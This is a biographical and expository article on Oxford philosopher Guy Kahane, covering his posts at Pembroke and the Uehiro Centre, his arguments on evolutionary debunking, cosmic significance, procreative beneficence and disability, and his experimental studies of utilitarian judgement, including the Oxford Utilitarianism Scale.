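# Guy Kahane: the career and work of an Oxford moral philosopher

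## Who is Guy Kahane, and what posts has he held?

Guy Kahane is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford, where he arrived as a graduate student in 1997 and has stayed since. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy lists him as Professor of Moral Philosophy in the Faculty, Fellow and Tutor in Philosophy at Pembroke College, and Senior Research Fellow at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a university research institute for ethics.

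Kahane started out in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how we could know them. In his first job he took up moral psychology and practical ethics, which applies moral philosophy to concrete questions in medicine, technology and public policy. In *Professor Guy Kahane*, his profile on the Pembroke website, he describes moral psychology as a project shared by several disciplines to understand the psychological, neural and evolutionary basis of human morality. His best-known experiments are about utilitarian thinking. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that we should always do what produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally.

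### Training

Kahane took a BA in philosophy and psychology at Tel Aviv University between 1993 and 1996, according to his 2017 CV. The psychology was useful, since much of his later research consists of experiments.

In 1997 Kahane moved to Oxford for the BPhil, a two-year master's degree in philosophy, and specialised in philosophy of mind, philosophy of logic and language, and Wittgenstein. David Wiggins, known for his work on identity and the objectivity of values, supervised his thesis. From 1999 to 2005 Kahane did a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, under Derek Parfit and John Broome. Parfit wrote *Reasons and Persons* (1984), on personal identity and what we owe to people who do not exist yet. Broome came to philosophy from economics and works on how to weigh benefits to different people against each other.

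Kahane describes his graduate work as mostly theoretical and metaethical. As a doctoral student he taught an undergraduate class on the later Wittgenstein, and in 2007 he published *Wittgenstein and His Interpreters*, a volume he edited with Edward Kanterian and Oskari Kuusela. Parfit's influence is easier to see in Kahane's articles. One of the first, from 2009, is about the non-identity problem, Parfit's puzzle over whether an act can wrong people who would never have existed without it.

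### The Uehiro Centre

Kahane's first job after his doctorate was at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, now the Uehiro Oxford Institute, where he still works. The Centre was founded in 2003 and grew out of talks in the late 1990s between the university and the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese nonprofit that promotes moral education. Roger Crisp, the current director, writes in the Institute's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025) that the Foundation first decided to fund a professorship of practical ethics. Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher with a medical degree, took the chair. He wanted the subject to be more firmly established in the university, and he persuaded the Foundation to fund a research centre as well.

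Much of the Centre's work was academic. Its staff published 147 articles in 81 journals in one year, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024). Staff also worked on policy that year. Hannah Maslen, a researcher at the Centre, was working with Thames Valley Police on how a force should divide its resources, and her colleague César Palacios-González was drafting a bill on uterus transplants with a senior member of Mexico's Chamber of Deputies. The Centre also ran public lectures, an essay prize and a blog on ethics in the news, for which Kahane has written about Botox, alien life and the pregnant man.

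Kahane joined the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics as a research associate and became Deputy Director and Research Fellow in 2006, about a year after finishing his doctorate. He was Savulescu's deputy for eleven years. Savulescu led the Centre until August 2022, when he left for a six-year professorship in medical ethics at the National University of Singapore and Crisp took over, as Crisp recounts in the Centre's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023).

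A deputy director helps the director run a centre, which means handling budgets, appointments and committees. Kahane sat on the Centre's Finance and Management Committee from 2007. He and Savulescu also published together from 2008, co-taught the graduate class in practical ethics, and shared grants, including £80,000 from Oxford's John Fell Fund for a project on brain reading and the privacy of the mind.

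Kahane says he began working on applied ethics, and with scientists, only after he joined the Centre. He was also a research associate of the Institute for Science and Ethics (2006–13) and the Future of Humanity Institute (2006–12). From 2009 he was Deputy Director of the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics, which deals with the ethics of brain science. He spent part of 2013 as a visiting fellow at a centre for ethics and technology in the Netherlands. He was an associate editor of two journals, first the *Journal of Medical Ethics* (2011–13) and then the Centre's own *Journal of Practical Ethics*.

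### Research fellow, tutor, professor

Alongside the Uehiro job, Kahane has nearly always had a post at a college. From 2007 to 2010 he was Fulford Junior Research Fellow at Somerville College, a fixed-term research post for someone early in their career. In 2010 he moved to Pembroke, again as a research fellow, to work on a project supported by the Wellcome Trust, the British charity that funds health research. The Trust had given him a University Award of £190,000 over five years, 2009 to 2014, for research on "Well-being, Consciousness, and Moral Decision-Making". According to his CV, it was only the second award of its kind. In 2010 he also received a larger grant, €400,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation, for work on intuition and emotion in moral decisions. He shared it with Stephan Schleim in Groningen and Birte Englich in Cologne.

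Posts like these tend to last only as long as their funding. The Wellcome award ended in 2014, and that year Kahane became Pembroke's Fellow and Tutor in Philosophy, a very different job. Oxford colleges admit their own undergraduates and teach them largely in tutorials, where a tutor meets one or two students at a time to discuss their essays. The tutor organises this teaching, does much of it, and as a fellow has a say in running the college.

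Kahane has sat on the Governing Body of Pembroke College since 2014 and became its head of philosophy in 2016. He teaches the first-year course in moral philosophy there, the later courses in ethics and practical ethics, and philosophy of mind, philosophy of cognitive science and Wittgenstein. He also became an Associate Professor in the Faculty of Philosophy in 2014, so he lectures to undergraduates from other colleges too. His first lecture courses were on the philosophy and economics of the environment (2015) and on metaethics (2016).

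Kahane received the title of Professor of Moral Philosophy in 2019 through Oxford's Recognition of Distinction awards, which Lady Margaret Hall describes as an annual review that confers the title of full professor on successful applicants (LMH, 2017). Candidates have to show that their research is influential and that they have taught well. Pembroke College's announcement, *Professor Guy Kahane receives ‘Professor of Moral Philosophy’ title*, pointed to a new master's course he had created and his work for the Uehiro Centre.

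The award changed Kahane's title but not his job. He does not hold the White's Chair in Moral Philosophy, an endowed Oxford professorship with a confusingly similar name. The university elected David Owens to succeed Jeff McMahan in that chair, according to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Owens from KCL to Oxford*, 2024).

### The master's course in practical ethics

The course Pembroke had in mind was the MSt (Master of Studies) in Practical Ethics, and it changed Kahane's role at the Uehiro Centre. In 2017 he gave up the deputy directorship and became the Centre's Director of Studies and Course Director of the MSt. A director of studies is responsible for teaching, including the courses offered, student admissions and supervisors, while the budget and general management are mainly other people's responsibility.

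The MSt is part-time, and many of its students have established careers in medicine, law or technology. The first group began in 2018. The university capped the first two intakes at 15 students each, but so many people applied that the Centre persuaded it to double the number from 2020. One later intake had 127 applications for 30 places. The next had 142 applications, and the one after that had 108 for 28 places, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). In 2024 the Centre hoped to double the intake again within five years, to about 60, but the latest figures show no growth yet. The most popular modules are newer ones on the ethics of AI and of data. Some students have gone on to doctorates, at Oxford and elsewhere, and a number have published their coursework in journals of medical ethics and bioethics.

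Kahane has also supervised doctoral students at the Centre. He and McMahan supervised Gary O'Brien, who was there from 2019 to 2023 and wrote about wild animal suffering and its bearing on population ethics and the long-term future.

### From Centre to Institute

In February 2024 Tetsuji Uehiro, the Foundation's chairman, and Irene Tracey, Oxford's Vice-Chancellor, signed a gift agreement in Tokyo. (Tracey, a neuroscientist, co-authored three brain-imaging papers with Kahane between 2008 and 2013.) The Uehiro Oxford Institute opened on 1 October 2024 and replaced the Centre, with Crisp as founding director. The university set out the plan that day in a news release, *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024).

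The Centre had belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but the Institute is big enough to stand outside any single faculty, within the university's Humanities Division. The Foundation has endowed it in perpetuity. The name no longer includes "practical ethics". Crisp explains that the Institute's question, how one should live, is still philosophical and practical, but that answering it takes experts from the sciences and the arts as well as philosophers. The Institute plans to advise outside groups that face ethical problems, and has already built an online tool to help museum trustees decide whether to return an object. One of its three main strands is a moral psychology laboratory under Joanna Demaree-Cotton, who has written with Kahane on the neuroscience of moral judgement.

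Kahane stayed on as Director of Studies, at two-thirds of full time. It is unclear when he stopped. The Uehiro Oxford Institute lists him on its staff page as Course Director of the MSt until 2024, but in April 2025 it still listed him in its annual report as Director of Studies and academic lead for the MSt. In the next report, a year later, Crisp thanked him for making the course one of the university's most successful and wrote that he had "now stood down as Director of Education", apparently a new name for the same post. Palacios-González, until then the deputy course director, succeeded him in both roles.

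The annual reports are probably the better guide, because the Institute wrote them at the time. They place the end of his term as Director of Studies between April 2025 and April 2026, but neither gives an exact date. The staff page's date of 2024 may be a mistake, or Kahane may have handed over the daily running of the course before giving up overall responsibility. Two other official pages are plainly out of date. His Pembroke profile still lists him as course director, and *Guy Kahane*, an older page from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, lists both jobs as running from 2017 to the present. The staff list of April 2026 no longer gives him a director's title and includes him among the Institute's research fellows.

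## What has he argued in metaethics and bioethics?

While he was Savulescu's deputy at the Uehiro Centre, Kahane wrote on his own about where our values come from and whether human life matters in so large a universe. With Savulescu he wrote about which children people should have and what counts as a disability. In both bodies of work he keeps returning to how far we can trust our intuitions, the judgements that seem right to us before we can give a reason for them.

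### Evolutionary debunking

Philosophers test moral theories against intuitions, so an intuition with an embarrassing origin is a tempting target. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out how an attack of this kind has to go when the origin is evolutionary:

1. We believe some moral claim because we have an intuition that it is true, and evolution explains the intuition.
2. Evolution does not track moral truth.
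3. So we are not justified in believing the claim.

Similarly, someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin might end up with a true belief, but once she notices how she formed it, she isn't justified in keeping it. The conclusion is only about justification, so the claim itself could still be true.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. Kahane's example is a medical theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't refute Marx, because he gave reasons for his ideas and they may be good. To debunk a belief, we have to show that no reliable process contributed to it alongside the unreliable one. That is easiest when people can give no further reasons for the belief and rely only on intuition, as often happens in ethics.

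One target is a familiar objection to utilitarianism. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that we evolved a strong aversion to violence at close quarters, and that killing at a distance is too recent to trigger it. Peter Singer, the best-known living utilitarian, adds that it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. If they are right, the intuition against pushing is not evidence against utilitarianism.

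Kahane points out that the argument depends on a metaethical assumption that its users tend to overlook. Evolution can have failed to lead us to the moral truth only if there is a truth independent of our attitudes, a view he calls objectivism. Someone who thinks values come from our own concerns, as Bernard Williams, one of utilitarianism's sharpest critics, did, can dismiss the argument.

His bigger complaint is that the debunking undermines more than Greene and Singer want it to. Greene suggests that we neglect distant children because our ancestors never dealt with anyone far away, and finds it uncomfortable to defend the neglect once we know this. But evolution also explains why we care about the child next door, so we could just as well conclude that we needn't help anybody. Egoism faces the same problem, since evolution explains our concern for ourselves, as well as our beliefs about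 pleasure, pain and death.

Two other philosophers had already taken the argument this far. Richard Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified, though we might keep them as a useful fiction. Sharon Street finds total scepticism about value so implausible that she rejects objectivism instead. Neither conclusion lets utilitarians use the argument against their opponents alone.

Singer thinks evolution doesn't discredit utilitarianism, because impartial concern for everyone would not have helped our ancestors reproduce and so must come from reason. Kahane responds by imagining a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor objects that the backyard is nothing special and that the man ought to count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. In the same way, if evolution discredits our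 concern for family and friends, extending that concern to strangers doesn't rescue it.

An obvious objection is that evolution can't explain all our values, which vary a great deal between cultures and over time. Kahane agrees that Joyce and Street have gaps to fill here. If evolution has shaped only some of our values, and we can roughly tell which, then we should trust those less and keep the rest, which would bring selective debunking back. He replies that evolution has probably shaped very many of them, including the belief that pain is bad, and that the values that survived would be closer to Nietzsche's than to Singer's. He admits that this is speculation.

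*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, a survey of what evolutionary science can tell us about ethics, contains a deeper form of the objection. People may sometimes hold a moral belief because they have recognised that it is true. If so, an explanation that mentions only evolution and culture is incomplete, as it would be for a mathematician's belief in a theorem. This is a good reason to doubt the first premise, but it doesn't help Greene and Singer, because their opponents can say the same about the intuition against pushing.

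Singer tried again in 2012 with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, starting from a problem that Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, never solved. Reason seemed to Sidgwick to support both self-interest and universal benevolence, the principle that one person's good matters no more than another's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our families but can't explain universal benevolence. They conclude that reason supports only benevolence.

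In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) grants them all of this but argues that it doesn't help them. Universal benevolence requires us to weigh everyone's good equally, but it does not specify what anyone's good consists of. Utilitarians usually begin with the claim that suffering is bad. Yet hardly any belief has a simpler evolutionary explanation, since, as Street observes, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would not leave many descendants.

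De Lazari-Radek and Singer might say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but parents who think they owe more to their own children can say the same of their belief. De Lazari-Radek and Singer might instead say that we are entitled to start from our deepest convictions, since without some starting point we couldn't show that perception or mathematics is reliable either. But favouring one's own children is a deep conviction for many people. If they gave up objectivism, evolution would threaten neither belief, but universal benevolence would be much harder to defend, because moral truth would depend on human attitudes that are mostly partial.

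The most promising escape, it seems to me as it may to many readers, gets only a footnote.

One objection is that we seem to know pain is bad simply by feeling it, and no story about our ancestors could undermine that. Kahane finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels. But he replies that knowing what pain is like differs from knowing that it is objectively bad, and he doubts that we can make sense of perceiving the badness directly. Anyone who thinks we can will probably not find his dilemma compelling. He advises utilitarians to help block debunking arguments and defend their theory on other grounds.

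### Cosmic significance

People have drawn equally bleak conclusions from astronomy. The observable universe is at least 93 billion light years across and contains something like 300 sextillion stars, and writers from Pascal to Bertrand Russell have felt crushed by how small we are in comparison. Williams argued that this worry is confused because there is no cosmic point of view from which we could fail to measure up. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) thinks the worry makes sense but that people worry about the wrong thing.

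Kahane separates value from significance. A pain is just as bad in a vast universe as in a tiny one, because its badness depends on how it feels. Something's significance is how much attention it deserves, given everything else of value in view. A stain on your suit is a small misfortune, but if you have just witnessed a terrible tragedy, it deserves no attention at all. He imagines an incident that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette*, gets a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire, and doesn't appear in the annals of England.

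Kahane argues that our cosmic significance depends on how much attention we deserve when everything is taken into account. A big universe makes us feel small because we imagine competing with all of it for attention, but empty space doesn't deserve any. If you lie in agony among rows of other sufferers, your pain is one of many, but if you are the only sufferer, it makes no difference whether you are in a closet or a huge empty hall.

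Kahane argues that our cosmic significance depends on whether we are alone in the universe, and he calls the argument "embarrassingly simple". We have value, and if we are alone, nothing else in the universe does. We would then be the only thing in it that matters, and so have immense cosmic significance. If there are others, there are probably a great many, and our significance shrinks accordingly. We have no evidence of life elsewhere so far, so we don't know which is true.

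Kahane argues that Williams confuses the question of where value comes from with the question of how much something matters. The cosmic point of view includes everything, but it implies nothing about the source of value. Even if all value comes from human concerns, we can still ask how much something matters on the largest scale, just as someone who thinks numbers are a human invention can still calculate the age of the universe.

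A harder objection is that lifeless things might have value too. If the Grand Canyon is valuable in itself, so are trillions of canyons on other planets, and their combined value might outweigh ours. Kahane finds it absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of all the canyons. He thinks that either canyons have value only when someone contemplates them, or no amount of their value could outweigh that of thinking and feeling beings. The second claim is strong, and he defends it mostly by saying that the alternative is hard to believe.

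That is an appeal to intuition, and so is his premise that suffering and sentient life matter, for which he cites overwhelming agreement. These are among the convictions he considers easiest to debunk. He isn't contradicting himself, since he never says the debunking succeeds, and it fails if objectivism is false. But readers worried by the earlier paper will not find much reassurance in this one.

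Kahane needs a further premise to get from the significance of life on Earth to that of human beings, because we share the planet with other sentient animals. He relies on the common view that human intelligence gives our lives a special value, or at least a greater capacity for well-being. This does not make any individual important, because there are more than seven billion other people. Adapting Sartre, Kahane writes that "insignificance is other people". God's existence would not help either, since we would hardly count next to a perfect being. If we are alone, this mainly gives us a responsibility, because our extinction might be the end of everything of value. Kahane thinks we are careless about this risk.

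### Choosing children

In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance* (2009), Kahane and Savulescu developed the principle of procreative beneficence, which Savulescu had proposed in 2001. According to the principle, people who plan to have a child and can choose among several possible children have a significant moral reason to choose the one whose genes give the best prospect of well-being. They defended it against the rival principle of procreative autonomy, which leaves the choice to the parents.

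The reason can't be that the other child would be harmed, because that child would not have existed if the parents had chosen differently. It is also only one reason among others. *From Abstinence to Assistance*, a recent paper on the principle and antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, notes that Savulescu now treats the principle as a duty that stronger reasons can override. Some critics object that a moral reason is not an obligation, and the title of the 2009 paper does make a stronger claim than the principle itself.

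Applying the principle to disability requires a definition of disability. On the medical model, a disability is a harmful departure from normal human functioning, while on the social model, any disadvantage comes from prejudice. In *Disability*, Savulescu and Kahane (2011) propose a third definition, which they call welfarist. On this definition, a disability is a stable physical or psychological property of a person that significantly reduces that person's well-being in given circumstances, leaving aside the effects of social prejudice against them.

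This definition doesn't depend on what is normal, and some of its results are odd. Asthma and short sight count as disabilities, so everyone has some disability. Poor impulse control may be a worse disability than a missing arm. For the few people who desperately want to lose a healthy limb and aren't helped by any therapy, having the limb might be the disability. Calling something a disability gives us a reason to address it, but we could do so by changing the person's surroundings instead of the person.

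Some couples with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, have had IVF and asked the clinic to test their embryos so that they could have a child with dwarfism. They argue that being little is only a difference, and that a short child would do better in a home they have already adapted. Suppose one such couple has two embryos, one with the condition and one without.

Under the definition, the adapted home is part of the circumstances and counts in the parents' favour, though the child will also have to live outside it. Savulescu and Kahane doubt that achondroplasia, apart from the effects of prejudice, lowers the quality of life much, and call it at most a mild disability. Under the principle, if the condition is even slightly disabling and nothing makes up for it, the parents have a reason to choose the other embryo, but it is weak and other reasons might outweigh it.

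Savulescu and Kahane's definition of disability leaves out the effects of prejudice, but their principle, as worded, is about expected well-being, which prejudice may well reduce. So the principle could count against an embryo with a condition that isn't a disability by their definition. By the same reasoning, parents in a racist society would have a reason to prefer a child of the favoured colour. Savulescu and Kahane can answer that parents may have a stronger reason to refuse to go along with injustice, but then they are relying heavily on moral reasons outside the principle.

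They take a firmer position on deafness. In 2001 Sharon Duchesneau and Candy McCullough, a deaf couple in the United States, wanted a deaf child, so they had a son using sperm from a friend whose family had been deaf for five generations. Savulescu and Kahane reply that a deaf person misses music and voices, may not hear an alarm, and has to live in a world that relies on speech. Society could arrange some of this differently, they argue, but that doesn't make every existing arrangement unjust. They accept that deafness might be a trivial disability in a well-resourced deaf community, and that for some deaf adults becoming able to hear could be worse than staying deaf.

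All of this depends on knowing what makes a life go well, which philosophers have disagreed about for 2,500 years. Savulescu and Kahane answer that the main theories mostly agree about particular cases. Chronic pain, for example, makes a life worse whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or objective goods such as knowledge and friendship. That answer is reasonable for chronic pain but much less so for deafness, where people disagree about whether the condition makes a life worse. *Well-being and enhancement* similarly argues that, without a clear account of well-being, the welfarist definition of enhancement doesn't give concrete reasons for doing anything.

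The principle has become more practical since 2009, because clinics can now score embryos on the combined effect of many genes, a technique called polygenic embryo screening. A recent review of the debate, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, found that writers often cite procreative beneficence in favour of screening. Patients point out that the "best" embryo may not lead to a pregnancy, a difficulty that the philosophers had not dwelt on.

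### Disability as a mere difference

Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher at the University of Virginia who has limited mobility herself, argues that a disability makes someone's body unusual but does not, by itself, make their life worse. She calls this the mere-difference view. She applies it only to physical disabilities, as *Is it ever morally permissible to select for deafness in one’s child?* points out. *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability* calls her view arguably the most influential recent theory of disability.

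Critics say that if disability were a mere difference, it would be fine to cause it. In 2014 Barnes answered that a defender of her view can still condemn most ways of causing disability, for example because becoming disabled is often painful and disruptive even if being disabled is not bad. Where the critics go further, she argued, they assume that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.

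Kahane and Savulescu replied in 2016 that there is nothing wrong with rejecting a view because of what it implies. We object to moral relativism, for instance, because it would make female genital mutilation right in some cultures, without first checking that relativists share our horror. They also argued that Barnes has no single explanation of why causing disability is wrong, whereas theirs is that it makes people's lives worse. They said disability reduces a person's good options even without prejudice, since a hearing person can learn sign language but a deaf person can't listen to classical music.

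Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, says that she never accused anyone of begging the question, and that Kahane and Savulescu attribute to her several claims she doesn't hold. She accepts that some disadvantages would remain in a just society. For example, she would still be worse at running, but it doesn't follow that her life would be worse overall. Michael Phelps has more physical ability than the rest of us, and nobody infers that he has more well-being. She doesn't expect a single explanation, because people can cause disability in so many different ways.

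Her main argument is that the feeling that disability must be bad is weak evidence that it is, however widely people share it. Majorities have often been wrong about the lives of minorities who told them otherwise, as they were about gay people in the 1950s, and the mistakes did a lot of harm. Studies also find that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are with their lives. Kahane ought to take this argument seriously, since he holds that an intuition loses its force once we learn that its source is unreliable.

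Barnes seems to have the stronger case about what her paper claimed. The two sides disagree less about disability itself than their tone suggests. Both think that the effect of a disability depends on circumstances, and that prejudice makes it worse. They disagree about whether common disabilities would still usually lower well-being without prejudice. Under the welfarist definition, that is partly an empirical question, so disabled people's reports about their own lives should count heavily in answering it.

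### Enhancement

If normality has no moral importance, it is hard to see why doctors should cure disease but not improve healthy people. In *The Concept of Harm and the Significance of Normality*, Kahane and Savulescu consider whether we have as much reason to raise someone's IQ from 100 to 130 as from 70 to 100, if both would add equally to well-being. Kahane's only edited book besides the Wittgenstein volume is *Enhancing Human Capacities* (2011), a collection on this debate that he edited with Savulescu and Ruud ter Meulen. In *Normal Human Variation* (2013), Kahane and Savulescu complain that the debate dwelt too much on radical changes to human nature, which are unlikely soon and may be impossible. They argue that enhancement could transform lives without taking anyone outside the normal human range.

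The political philosopher Michael Sandel has a more basic objection. He argues that parents who design their children show a drive to mastery and lose their openness to the "unbidden", meaning what comes to us without our choosing it. He thinks non-believers can share this concern. In *Mastery Without Mystery*, Kahane (2011) replies that if God exists, nothing is wholly unbidden, because everything that happens goes back to someone's will. If God doesn't exist, parents who don't choose their child's genes really are leaving them to chance, which is an odd way to treat something we care about. Banning a technology to preserve the unbidden is also a way of taking control. People already choose whom to have children with, and when, which shows that some control is compatible with being a good parent, though Sandel could still question how much control is.

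## What did he and his collaborators find about utilitarian judgement?

Greene drew on both brain scans and evolution to attack the intuition that it is wrong to push someone in front of a trolley. Kahane had answered the evolutionary part through philosophical argument alone. He also ran experiments with a changing group of psychologists and neuroscientists, which led him to think that the standard studies of utilitarian thinking had missed its most important part.

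### Greene's account

In a sacrificial dilemma, you can save several people only by killing or harming one. The best-known example is the footbridge case, the version of the trolley story in which you would have to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people. Utilitarians usually approve of pushing. Philosophers call the judgement that you shouldn't push deontological, meaning that it follows a duty, here the duty not to kill, even if breaking it would lead to a better outcome.

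Greene thinks two mental processes compete when we consider the case. Imagining the push sets off a quick emotional reaction against it, which most of us go along with. To approve of pushing, we have to override that reaction by reasoning more slowly about the numbers. In scanning studies published in 2001 and 2004, Greene and his colleagues found that people took longer to give utilitarian answers. These answers went with more activity in brain areas involved in deliberate reasoning, while deontological answers went with more activity in areas involved in emotion. Greene concluded that utilitarian thinking in general relies more on reasoning and deontological thinking more on emotion, which reflects well on utilitarians.

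Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is important for emotion, are unusually willing to push, which seems to fit Greene's account. But in 2008 Kahane and the philosopher Nicholas Shackel published a short piece in *Nature* questioning whether the patients were really being utilitarian. Such patients are also unusually likely to turn down unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, even though a refusal leaves both players with nothing and a utilitarian would normally take the money.

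### Intuitive and counterintuitive judgements

In the footbridge case, the utilitarian answer is also the counterintuitive one, so we can't tell whether the brain activity in a scan is due to the answer being utilitarian or being counterintuitive. In *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* (2012), Kahane, Wiech and colleagues added dilemmas in which the deontological answer is counterintuitive. Kant, for example, held that we may not lie even to prevent a murder, and hardly anyone agrees with him.

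Eighteen people gave their unreflective answers to each dilemma. At least 12 of them chose the deontological answer in eight dilemmas and the utilitarian answer in ten others. Five of the eight came from Greene's studies. Sixteen other volunteers then answered the dilemmas in a scanner and rated how difficult each one was.

The volunteers found counterintuitive answers harder to give than intuitive ones, but they didn't find utilitarian answers harder than deontological ones. Counterintuitive answers of both kinds were associated with more activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, an area that may help to resolve emotional conflict. Utilitarian answers, taken together, were not associated with any distinctive brain activity. In *On the Wrong Track* (2012), Kahane compares approving of the push with what he calls an "ultra-deontological" judgement, the refusal to tell a lie that would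 prevent harm. Brain activity was strikingly similar for the two judgements.

Some of the results fit less well. Deontological answers were associated with activity in two brain areas that intuitiveness couldn't explain. Counterintuitive answers also took no longer than intuitive ones, which is odd if people were reasoning their way past an intuition. The study didn't find the activity that Greene had reported in reasoning areas, but with only 16 participants it could easily have missed it.

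In 2014 Greene, Joseph Paxton and Tommaso Bruni replied, disputing that the deontological judgements in the new dilemmas were counterintuitive. The classification does look open to doubt, since up to a third of the judges could disagree with it.

Katja Wiech and Irene Tracey, neuroscientists in Oxford's anaesthetics department, brought expertise in imaging. They and Kahane also looked at why some people approve of pushing when most don't. *Cold or calculating* (2013) found that people who often approved tended to enjoy effortful thinking, as Greene would expect, but also often scored high on "psychoticism", a trait involving low empathy and antisocial tendencies. Of the two traits, only psychoticism was associated with lower activity in a brain area linked to guilt and empathic concern. Fundação Bial (2013), a Portuguese foundation that funded the scans with the Wellcome Trust, highlights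 a similar result in its summary of the project. So some people may approve of pushing because they have thought harder about it, and others because harming someone bothers them less.

### Do people who would push care more about others?

If the second explanation is often right, willingness to sacrifice one person may be poor evidence of concern for everyone. Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested this in four online studies of 194, 283, 190 and 232 Americans, reported in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015). Kahane's collaborators included Jim Everett, a young experimental psychologist, Brian Earp, who worked on both psychology and ethics, and Miguel Farias, a psychologist of religion who had already worked on the scanning studies.

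They reasoned that if people approve of pushing because they want to promote the good of all, they should also care more than others do about distant strangers. The studies looked for correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two things don't rise or fall together.

The participants in the first study were ordinary members of the public. Those who endorsed more sacrifices scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits (r = .29). They were also more lenient about business misconduct (r = .25), such as an underpaid executive adding about $3,000 a year to his expenses.

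In the second, participants imagined getting a $100 bonus, which they could keep or give to a charity for people in the developing world. Those who endorsed more sacrifices gave slightly less (−.12), though the difference disappeared once the researchers took psychopathic traits into account. Participants were also more willing to sacrifice someone if doing so would also save their own life, which shouldn't matter to an impartial judge.

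In the third study, participants responded to views that utilitarians such as Singer hold, for instance that well-off people in the West should help the poor abroad. Their responses were unrelated to their judgements about sacrifice (a correlation of −.03). In the fourth, participants faced seven new "greater good" dilemmas, such as whether to save one's mother or an important peacemaker, and their answers were again unrelated to their judgements about sacrifice (−.04).

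In the fourth study, participants also received a real bonus of up to a dollar and could donate some of it. Their donations were unrelated to their answers to either kind of dilemma. This was surprising, and it is a problem for both sides, because the new dilemmas were supposed to capture genuine concern for others. The result may only show that a dollar is too little to test generosity, and 41% of participants gave nothing.

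In these studies, people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several didn't show greater concern for strangers. This finding was more consistent than the link with psychopathic traits, which was modest and disappeared in the third study. The studies don't show that people who would push are generally selfish.

Kahane thinks this shouldn't surprise us. In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), he argues that the core aim of utilitarianism is to promote everyone's good impartially. Utilitarians reject rules against harm only because the rules can get in the way of that aim. Egoists reject such rules too, but they don't care about everyone's good.

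### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017; in print 2018), Kahane, Everett and colleagues went on to measure both sides of utilitarianism, which they call impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Impartial beneficence means promoting everyone's well-being equally, even when this requires self-sacrifice. Instrumental harm means harming some people as a means to a greater good. Sacrificial dilemmas measure only attitudes to instrumental harm, and earlier questionnaires had largely the same limitation.

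Lucius Caviola, Nadira Faber and Molly Crockett, all from Oxford's psychology department, joined the collaboration for this paper. Kahane had already worked with Caviola and Everett on why donors focus so much on a charity's overheads, and with Faber and Crockett on how concern for other people makes us optimistic on their behalf. He had also written on enhancement with Earp. Everett and Crockett had studied how people regard someone who makes a sacrificial choice. The group could therefore draw on philosophy and on experimental work on giving and moral character.

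They began by collecting over 200 items from earlier research, but most were variations on pushing the man or diverting the trolley. After also going through the philosophical literature, they had 94 statements, which they sent for comment to 11 moral philosophers, including Singer and Kahane's former supervisor, Broome. They then gave 77 statements to 960 people online, who rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

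Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding statements that each person tends to answer in a similar way, produced four groups. The researchers dropped a group about lying and promises, because few people think it is always wrong to lie. They dropped another about traditional morality, because many people who reject it aren't utilitarians. They cut the other two groups down to nine statements and tested these on 282 more people.

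They report that two factors fitted the answers better than one or three. But they tested the one-factor and three-factor versions on 15 statements and the two-factor version on nine, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A better reason to keep the two factors separate is that people's scores on them were almost uncorrelated (.04 in the first sample and .14 in the second).

Five of the nine statements measure impartial beneficence, including one that it is "just as wrong to fail to help someone" as to harm them yourself. The other four measure instrumental harm, including one that it is sometimes "morally necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage" if this saves more people overall.

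The score for each part is the average of the answers to its statements. Suppose Anna answers 6, 5, 6, 6 and 7 to the first five statements, and 2, 1, 1 and 2 to the other four. She scores 6 for impartial beneficence and 1.5 for instrumental harm. Ben answers 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2, then 6, 7, 7 and 6, so he scores 2 and 6.5. Each of them averages 4 over all nine statements, although they disagree about nearly everything. This is why Kahane and his colleagues recommend looking mainly at the separate scores. Few people score high on both parts, and only about one in 20 had an overall average of 5 or more.

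The 282 people in the second sample also answered questions about their personality and beliefs. These are the correlations with each part of the scale, with "none" where the result was not statistically significant:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | .33 | −.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | none | .30 |
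| Religiosity | .15 | none |
| Imagined gift to charity | .40 | none |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | none | none |

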